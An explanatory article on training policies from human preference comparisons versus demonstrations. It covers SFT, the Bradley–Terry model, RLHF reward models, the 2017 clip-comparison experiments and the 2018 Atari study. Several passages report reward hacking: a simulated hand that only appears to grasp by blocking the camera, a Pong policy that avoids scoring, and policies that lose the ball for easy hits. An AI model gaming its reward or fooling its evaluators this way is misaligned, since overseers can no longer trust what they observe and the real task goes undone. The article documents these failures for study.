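# Learning behaviour from human preference comparisons instead of demonstrations

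## Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards: three ways to specify behaviour

Learning from human preferences means training a system on people's judgements of what it does, instead of showing it what to do. The system makes two attempts at a task, a person says which is better, and training shifts the system towards behaviour that wins such comparisons. The main alternative, which is simpler, is to record someone doing the task well and train the system to copy the recording. Developers of AI assistants use both. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the preference-based methods to a combination of ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control.

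A policy is the part of a system that chooses what to do or say next. Today it is usually a neural network. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The notation π(y|x) means the probability that policy π produces response y in situation x. Training needs a signal about which way to change these probabilities. People can supply that signal as demonstrations, comparisons, or a rule that computes a reward.

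### Imitation and the base model

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour from a person or another model. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that learned to fly along a forest trail without any practice flights. A hiker walked the trail wearing cameras, and a network learned to predict the hiker's walking direction from each image.

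Large language models begin with much the same procedure on a vast scale. In pretraining, a network learns to predict each token in books, news articles, code and forum threads from the tokens before it. The people who wrote the text are in effect the demonstrators, though they did not intend to be. The resulting base model learns a great deal from prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding how to multiply multi-digit numbers.

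A base model continues documents, and the most likely continuation can be a poor reply to a person. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, but then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, also correct but not asked for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute such failures to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

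A suitable prompt closes part of this gap. If the input looks like a transcript of a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt made of fourteen such transcripts, and call the result a rudimentary assistant. Base models have also become more flexible as developers have improved the training data mixture, so they probably differ less from finished assistants than they once did.

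Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes more of the gap by further imitation. Labellers, people whom a developer pays to write or judge examples, write good answers to a set of prompts. The base model then trains on those answers to reduce the loss

loss = −log π(y|x)

where x is the prompt and y is the labeller's answer. If the policy gives the answer a probability of 1, the loss is zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. A language model writes token by token, so the loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Pretraining uses the same formula, with ordinary documents in place of the labellers' answers.

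This loss depends only on the probability the policy gives to the example, so it can be the same for a harmless change of wording and a false answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the labeller has written "The capital is Canberra." One policy gives "The" a probability of one half and gives the other half to "Australia's", which could begin an equally good sentence. Its loss at that token is −log 0.5, or 0.69 using natural logarithms. Another policy gives the opening words a probability of one, but then splits its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney". Its loss at "Canberra" is again 0.69. The loss is also lowest when the policy reproduces its demonstrators exactly, including their weak answers, so minimising it does not train the policy to do better than they did.

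Behaviour cloning is also weak on long tasks, because the demonstrations cover only situations that the demonstrator got into. A policy that makes a mistake soon reaches situations the demonstrator avoided, where it has no examples to copy and is likely to err again. Even if errors did not compound in this way, a policy with a 1% chance of error at each step would complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner acts and the demonstrator then supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, though this requires more work from the demonstrator.

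### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison is a judgement that one of two attempts is better. It carries at most one bit of information, far less than a written answer of several hundred tokens. But the labeller judges each attempt as a whole, and the attempts can be the learner's own. A labeller who compares an answer naming Canberra as Australia's capital with one naming Sydney will choose based on that fact and ignore the phrasing.

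Training needs numbers, and the usual way to get from "A beat B" to a number is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every attempt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one attempt beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead gives a value close to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to pairs of short video clips. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

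Suppose A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.818, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about four times in five, equivalent to a lead of roughly 260 rating points in chess. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. That is −log 0.818, or 0.20, if the labeller picks A, and −log 0.182, or 1.70, if the labeller picks B.

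Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and it adjusts them more when the labeller's choice was less expected. If the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeller will choose A, a vote for A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.18, while a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.82. These adjustments cancel out on average when labellers choose A 82% of the time. The size of the gap therefore comes from how often labellers disagree, even though none of them scored either attempt.

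Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the predicted preference. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also differ by 1.5, so they give the same 0.82. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains in statistical terms that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and a score above zero does not mean that an attempt is acceptable. If both attempts are dreadful, the comparison still picks out the less dreadful one. Multiplying the scores does change the prediction, and doubling them to 4.0 and 1.0 raises it to 0.95.

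The assumption of a single scale is strong. If half the labellers strongly prefer terse answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the fitted gap between a terse answer and a long one is zero, the same as if nobody had a preference. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues list noise and differences between labellers among the field's basic statistical problems.

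Developers could keep the scores for a handful of attempts in a list. With text, people can compare only a small fraction of the possible answers, so developers fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. According to Liu and colleagues, the common recipe is to take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with an output that produces a single number. The network can then score answers that no person has looked at, but its scores for answers unlike any that people have compared are extrapolations and can be wrong.

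### Rewards, trial and error, and self-play

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the usual way to train a policy from scores. The policy makes attempts, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely without ever showing the policy a correct answer. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.3. A correct answer scores 0.7 above this average, so training raises its probability, while a wrong answer scores 0.3 below it and becomes less likely. After many rounds, the policy answers correctly almost every time.

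In the widely used policy-gradient methods, each attempt changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(r − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

where y is the attempt, r its reward and b the average reward. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes y more likely. SFT moves the parameters in a direction of the same form, but there a labeller wrote y and every example has the same weight. In RL the policy wrote y, and the weight can be negative, so training can push the policy away from its own bad habits. SFT has no direct means of doing that, because a demonstration contains no record of what the learner would have done wrong.

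Learning from rewards is difficult because a policy has to find good behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. Zhang and colleagues note that the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is among the hardest for RL because it awards points so rarely. A policy that has already learned by imitation makes some decent attempts from the start, which is one reason that systems later trained on rewards still use demonstrations.

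The reward can come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The whole procedure is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually includes a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. A shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. The reward can also come from a program that checks a test, an answer or the result of a game. This is called a verifiable reward, and it involves no human judgement once someone has written the program.

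The rules of a board game already amount to such a program, and they let a learner train by self-play, with no human examples of play. Self-play is RL in which the opponent, partner or setter of problems is a copy or an earlier version of the learner. In the simplest form, for a game like Go, two copies play to the end and the rules determine who won. Training then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, which matters because a beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were good.

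### What each source asks of people

Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task, and for some tasks no such person exists. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which a person can hardly steer through the right movements. People can demonstrate other tasks, such as writing a good answer, but this takes time and expertise. Qualities such as tone or politeness also have no single correct version to write down.

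Comparisons require someone who can tell better behaviour from worse, which in many fields is easier than demonstrating the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compare the person giving feedback to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but can still improve it. But judging can also be hard. A labeller who cannot follow two proofs may well choose the one that looks more convincing, and training will then favour proofs that look convincing, whether or not they are correct.

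A reward rule requires someone to state in advance what counts as success. This is trivial for chess. For a robot scrambling an egg, an example from Christiano and colleagues, the rule would have to work from sensor readings, and a simple rule would often reward behaviour that isn't what people wanted. Sometimes it is also hard to justify the size of a reward or penalty. When Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng designed a simulated cancer treatment for RL in 2009, they had to assign a value to a patient's death and chose −60, but it is hard to say why that is a better choice than −50 or −600.

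### Preference learning before 2017

Researchers were training policies from comparisons on small problems well before language models made the idea famous. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots, where an expert could neither demonstrate one robot's part nor write a reward for it but could still rank what the robots did. The method was tested on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. *APRIL*, by the same researchers in 2012, added a way to choose the most useful next attempt to show the expert, and tested it on the cancer simulation and on a simulated car that must rock its way out of a valley. After about 15 rounds, the algorithm matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning had needed only two rounds on the cancer task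 and about seven on the car, so one good demonstration could still replace a fair number of comparisons. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used comparisons between pairs of short runs from the same starting point in four standard control problems, including balancing a bicycle. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen queries were as effective as more than 500 random ones. Other researchers ranked the actions available in a given state instead of whole runs. The scale was tiny by later standards. The car's policy in *APRIL* had 37 parameters, and Wilson and colleagues described the car to their learner through hand-picked powers and products of its position and speed. Both *APRIL* and the work of Wilson and colleagues used a program in place of the expert, which left open whether the methods would work with the judgements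 of real people.

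## Simulated robots and Atari games trained from comparisons of short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural-network policies on comparisons made by real people, in tasks far larger than balancing a bicycle or rocking a car out of a valley. They were interested in tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well, such as moving a simulated one-legged body. They also wanted a method that non-experts could use without spending much time.

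The main difficulty was saving human time. RL on tasks of this size takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people can watch and grade. The researchers therefore asked people about a small sample of the behaviour, fitted a reward model to their answers, and used the model to grade the rest.

### How the algorithm works

Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts in the simulator or game, at random to begin with, and a standard RL algorithm trains it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
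- The system cuts short clips out of this behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person, who picks the better one.
- The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the updated version goes back to grading the policy.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards comparisons marked "can't tell".

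The reward model gives a score to each moment, but people judge whole clips. To connect the two, the algorithm adds up the scores over the clip and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R(A) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ)

Here oₜ is what the policy observes at step t of the clip, aₜ is the action it takes, and k is the number of steps, which ranged from 15 to 60 in the robotics tasks. One answer doesn't show which steps made the clip better, so the model is trained on many pairs to find the scores for single steps that best explain all the answers together.

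People also press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the right answer is. The plain formula makes no allowance for this. If clip A leads by 10 points, the formula predicts a vote for A with a probability of 0.99995, and a single mistaken vote for B produces a loss of 10 and a strong push to change the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction to

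P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(R(A) − R(B)) + 0.05

The prediction can no longer exceed 0.95. The same mistaken vote gives a loss of 3.0 and hardly changes the scores, because the model allows for error.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each one trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward is the average of their normalised outputs. The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has every network predict which clip the person will prefer in each pair, and selects the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

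People compare clips throughout training, but less often as it goes on. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy at the start, so that the reward model had initial data to learn from. Later comparisons covered behaviour the policy had since learned.

### Results on tasks with a known reward

The first experiments used eight robotics tasks in a physics simulator called MuJoCo and seven Atari games, all of which already had a reward function. The researchers hid the reward from the learner and used it only to measure the result. They also removed several clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and they stopped the robotics simulator from ending an attempt when the robot fell over.

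The experiments compared three sources of training signal. Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm gave the human answers, except on two robotics tasks, where one of the researchers did. A program gave "synthetic" answers by always picking the clip with the higher true reward. Ordinary RL on the true reward served as the benchmark.

On the robotics tasks, the researchers collected 700 human answers per task and also ran the method with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic answers. With 700 labels, the method came close to ordinary RL on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. These figures are somewhat rough because each human result comes from one training run, while the others are averages of five.

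With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than RL on the true reward, even though the labels contained no information beyond that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from. A reward model tends to assign some reward to whatever usually comes before success, so the policy gets useful feedback earlier. The published conference version adds two other possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and the settings that control exploration.

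The Atari games were harder. The human version used 5,500 answers per game. With only 3,300 synthetic labels, training matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels led to nearly the same performance as RL, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched RL, although the policy improved substantially. Human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers attributed the gap to mistakes, disagreement between contractors on the same run, and contractors' uneven pace of work, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations.

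The clearest failure was Qbert, where the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds from that game are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, than the paper did, saying that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games and naming Qbert and Breakout.

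In two tasks people did better than the program. One was Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved a useful step towards moving. The official reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but this did not work as well. The other task was Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking. An untrained policy steering at random almost never passes a car, so it learns very little from the true reward. The contractors also favoured clips in which the car was only catching up, and the resulting policy beat the ordinary RL algorithm used for comparison. It did about as well as DQN, another RL algorithm, which learned from the real score.

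In both results, people gave partial credit for progress toward the same goal that the reward function measured, so neither result means that they knew a better goal. The contractors' written instructions also specified what counted as good in each task, including how to break ties, so these experiments mainly tested whether comparisons can communicate a known goal to a learner.

Each experiment needed only 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time, and people took 3–5 seconds on average to compare two clips. They saw less than 1% of the policy's experience. For example, in an Atari run of 50 million steps, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

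### The backflip

The method is most useful where nobody has a reward function, and the best-known example is a backflip. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose official task is to hop forwards. One of the researchers watched pairs of clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could repeatedly flip backwards and land upright.

This took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, which rewarded backward rotation, height and a few other quantities. The robot learned to flip that way too, but OpenAI describes the result as much less elegant.

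The researchers taught two other behaviours in the same way. With 800 answers, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forwards on one leg. With about 1,300, the car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background scenery confused it. All three results are weaker evidence than the benchmark results, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success only by watching the videos. But the backflip is easy to judge by eye, and it's hard to see how anyone could have demonstrated it with Hopper's body. The paper does not compare the method with imitation on tasks that people can demonstrate, but later work did.

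### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with synthetic labels, removing one component at a time. The most important finding came from collecting all the comparisons at the start. The reward model learned only about the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no comparison had covered. The reward model's predictions there were unreliable, and RL pushed the policy towards whatever they overrated.

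In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Leike and colleagues describe the same failure when people stopped giving feedback early in training. Continued comparisons guard against it, because a person soon sees the long rallies and can vote against them.

In some tasks, asking about the clips on which the ensemble disagreed did worse than choosing pairs at random, although careful choice of questions had helped Wilson and colleagues a great deal. The networks' predictions may well differ most on strange clips that have little to do with the task. The researchers call their rule a crude approximation and say that ideally they would estimate how useful each answer would be.

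Two other experiments support the use of short clips and comparisons. In the robotics tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips provided more information per answer but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. The researchers also trained the reward model on each clip's true reward, which contains more information than a choice between two clips. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than plus or minus, neither version was consistently better.

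None of these changes addresses mistakes in the human judgement itself. In another experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped, because people would have kept approving this behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

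### Preference-based robot control in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent successor to the backflip is in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), in which Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a drone policy in simulation to fly continuous vertical loops. One person gave 1,000 usable answers comparing 1.25-second clips, and labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram quadrotor with no further training. The team also trained a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

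Their method also uses the ensemble to guide exploration. The policy receives a bonus at moments where the networks predict different rewards, which encourages it to try behaviour whose reward is still uncertain. In tests with synthetic labels, this version reached 88.4% of the performance of RL on a hand-written reward, while a standard method closer to the 2017 algorithm reached 55.2%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied widely.

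The same person wrote the hand-made reward and answered the 1,000 questions, but the reward agreed with their answers on only 60.7% of the pairs in which they had a preference, compared with 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement could also be noise, since nobody measured how often the person would give the same answer twice.

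A language model can also do the labelling. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. GPT-5-mini made all the comparisons, using numerical records of the robot's movements. The policies followed speed commands as well as or better than ones trained on an expert's reward function. People still had to describe good walking in words and decide how much weight to give to speed, stability and smoothness.

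A robot arm that moves at random will almost never set a table, so Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, began all their tasks with demonstrations and used comparisons to improve on them. Labellers named the qualities that mattered to them, such as speed or care, and picked a winner on each rather than overall. When a robot moves toast to a plate, for example, one attempt may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers it with the gripper alone, and it is hard to say which is better overall. For the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts produced 1,477 judgements.

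Across four tasks on a real robot arm, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. The contribution of the comparisons is clearer in a simulated task, where the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order. Imitating the demonstrations succeeded 4% of the time, and letting the robot practise and imitate its own successes as well raised this to 9%. Training on a single overall preference reached between 73% and 79%, and training on separate preferences for each quality reached 84%, a difference within the margin of error. The mixed quality of the demonstrations put imitation at a disadvantage, but the demonstrations gave the robot enough partly successful attempts for people to compare.

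## Comparisons tested against demonstrations in nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested comparisons and demonstrations, separately and together, on the same nine games. They kept six Atari games from the 2017 experiments and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. An expert game tester provided the demonstrations, which ranged from about 12 minutes of play in Breakout to 84 minutes in Qbert.

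### The four set-ups

- Imitation only: the policy learns to choose the demonstrator's actions and never trains on a reward.
- Comparisons only: the policy trains on a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips, as in 2017, but with a different RL algorithm.
- Both: the policy first imitates the demonstrations, then trains on a reward model fitted to comparisons of its own play.
- Both, with automatic labels: a program also pairs early clips of the policy with random clips of the demonstrator, and always marks the demonstrator's clip as better.

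The RL algorithm was deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and the policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. In the set-ups with demonstrations, a second term in the loss pushes the estimate for the demonstrator's action above all the others by a fixed margin. This term applies throughout training, so it keeps pulling the policy towards the demonstrator's play.

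Each run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 collected before RL began and the rest collected during it at a falling rate. Three smaller schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, a person would need about nine hours to label the largest schedule and an hour and a half to label the smallest. Most labels were synthetic, based on the game's hidden reward. Contractors labelled clips only in some additional runs of the third set-up.

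### Results by game

Training on both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed imitation in eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye. The paper's abstract gives the figure as seven, which probably refers to runs with only about 1,000 comparisons, since the discussion gives the same figure for those runs. In six games, the combination outperformed imitation under every condition, including the one with the fewest comparisons.

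The scores below come from synthetic labels on the full schedule. The table omits imitation scores because the paper plots them without listing the values. The last column shows scores for the same RL algorithm using demonstrations and the game's true reward.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
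| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations made the most difference in the three exploration games and Qbert. In Qbert, the policy did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode of play, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set.

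Private Eye was unusual because adding ordinary comparisons to the demonstrations made the policy much worse than plain imitation, and only the automatic labels prevented this. The same labels hurt performance in Breakout because the demonstrator never used the best tactic, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, but the human tester used for comparison was weak at both games. The tester never finished a game of Pong ahead, and played Enduro so poorly that the policy scored higher without the demonstrations. Gradually removing the imitation term from the loss raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy still needed the demonstrations.

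In six games, the combined method scored well below the demonstrator, even where it beat imitation. In Seaquest, this was partly because the policy never learned to surface the player's submarine, which has to come up from time to time. The researchers had hidden the ends of games from the learner and replaced them with a small penalty, which was less than the reward from the extra time spent shooting. Comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting enemies, because a clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with one worth 10.

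The choice of RL algorithm also had a large effect. With roughly 3,300 synthetic labels and no demonstrations, the 2017 algorithm scored about 10,000 in Beamrider and zero in Enduro, while the new one scored 4,000 in Beamrider and 1,400 in Enduro. Differences between the set-ups within this study are therefore more informative than its absolute scores.

### Why imitation did badly

A perfect copy of the demonstrator would only match the demonstrator's score, and the copies were far from perfect. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which introduced the RL algorithm and supplied the recordings, tested imitation on 42 Atari games, and the imitating policy scored below the demonstrator in all of them. When the policy could also practise with the game's reward, it beat the best demonstration in 14 games.

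The usual explanation is that small errors compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ εT²

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it incurs a loss on all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this loss by the probability and summing over t gives an expected total of at most about εT².

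With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which means failure at every step. The sum is about 37, so the bound is loose here, but 37 failed steps is still a lot for a learner that is right 99% of the time. If each mistake spoiled only the step where it happened, the total would be εT, or 1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed when the lower figure is achievable. Its bound is uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In tasks where the expert can recover quickly, u is small. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, which is why the paper's method, DAgger, asks the expert to label those situations. Atari games are long enough for errors to compound. The tester's games of Montezuma's Revenge,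 for example, averaged about 3,600 steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that imitation from recordings alone is less fragile than this suggests. Their analysis starts with the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, whereas the older one starts with the error rate at a single step. If the chance of departing is 1%, the average total loss over 100 steps is at most 1, even if every departure ruins the run. An error rate of 1% at each step, by contrast, can mean a 63% chance of departing somewhere over those 100 steps.

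They then show that ordinary behaviour cloning, with the same −log π loss as SFT, controls the chance of any departure directly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task matters only through R. If each step can earn up to 1, R is at most T, so the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T and not T². The older bound is still correct for a given ε. Its worst case requires errors scattered thinly over many runs, and this kind of training makes such runs rare as demonstrations accumulate.

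The result depends on strong conditions: the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the required number of demonstrations can again grow with T². If the network cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, the remaining error at each step can still be multiplied by the length of the task.

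Foster and colleagues tested their theory on Beamrider, among other tasks. They trained one network to play, then a second of the same design to imitate it. The gap between the two did not grow as the runs got longer. Human demonstrators are harder to copy. In most of the 42 games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, the network could not fully predict the person's actions even on the recordings it had trained on, perhaps because people use information missing from its input. The new guarantee therefore does not cover imitation of human Atari play, and compounding errors remain a plausible reason for the poor scores.

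Ibarz and colleagues found an extreme example of this fragility by accident. They had blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in live play, which reduced the policy's score to zero in the games where training relied most on demonstrations.

### Why comparisons are slow

Comparisons provide little information per hour of human time. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that each person provides a few hundred bits an hour. At 750 labels an hour and at most one bit per label, the maximum is 750 bits, and an answer that the reward model could already partly predict carries less than one bit. For example, if the model gives one clip an 82% chance of being preferred, the answer carries 0.68 bits on average. In the same hour, a demonstrator chooses one of 18 actions 54,000 times. Most of these choices are easy to predict from earlier ones, but together they still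 show a great deal about how to play. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes the same contrast in robotics, where a demonstration shows what a person would do at every step and a comparison shows only which of two whole attempts the person prefers.

Comparisons are also of little use when neither attempt contains anything worth preferring. This exploration problem arises in Montezuma's Revenge, where an untrained policy wanders about and dies without scoring. Almost every pair of its clips is a tie, so the reward model learns next to nothing and can't guide the policy towards better behaviour. More labels don't help, because the policy first has to produce a clip in which something good happens. A policy that has imitated a competent player sometimes reaches keys and doors, and people or programs can then judge which of its attempts were better.

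Demonstrations typically halved the human time, spent playing and labelling, needed to reach a given level of performance. Ibarz and colleagues put scores from all nine games on a common scale, from random play to the best result of any set-up. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score across the games was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

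The robotics method DemPref shows a similar saving on a much smaller scale. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. The reward is a weighted sum of a few quantities that the designers choose in advance, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. A demonstration gives a rough estimate of the weights, and comparisons then refine it.

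With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref estimated the weights as well as a method using only comparisons did with 30 comparisons in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm. Simulated users gave all the answers, and a program that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations. On the robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none.

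Bıyık and colleagues also proved that, under their model of human behaviour, collecting demonstrations first is at least as informative as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected, but the program can choose better questions once it has seen one. An earlier rule for choosing questions looked for pairs of attempts for which the person's answer was hardest to predict. That rule could choose two identical attempts, and comparing them teaches the program nothing. The improved rule favours questions where the program is unsure of the answer but the person would be sure.

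In a study with a real robot arm, 15 people trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the arm significantly better at the task after the combined training. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and after training on demonstrations alone, it often avoided an obstacle so strongly that it never reached for its goal. But they did not find the combined method significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

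### Human labels and synthetic labels

In the Atari study, contractors' labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games. They worked better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. Tests with deliberately corrupted synthetic labels showed that errors at this rate make little difference in most games but seriously harm performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

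The contractors also rewarded behaviour that the games do not. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The policy then sometimes learned to lose the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the score, and the policy became passive. They also preferred clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the policy got stuck repeating movements that they approved of but that made no progress.

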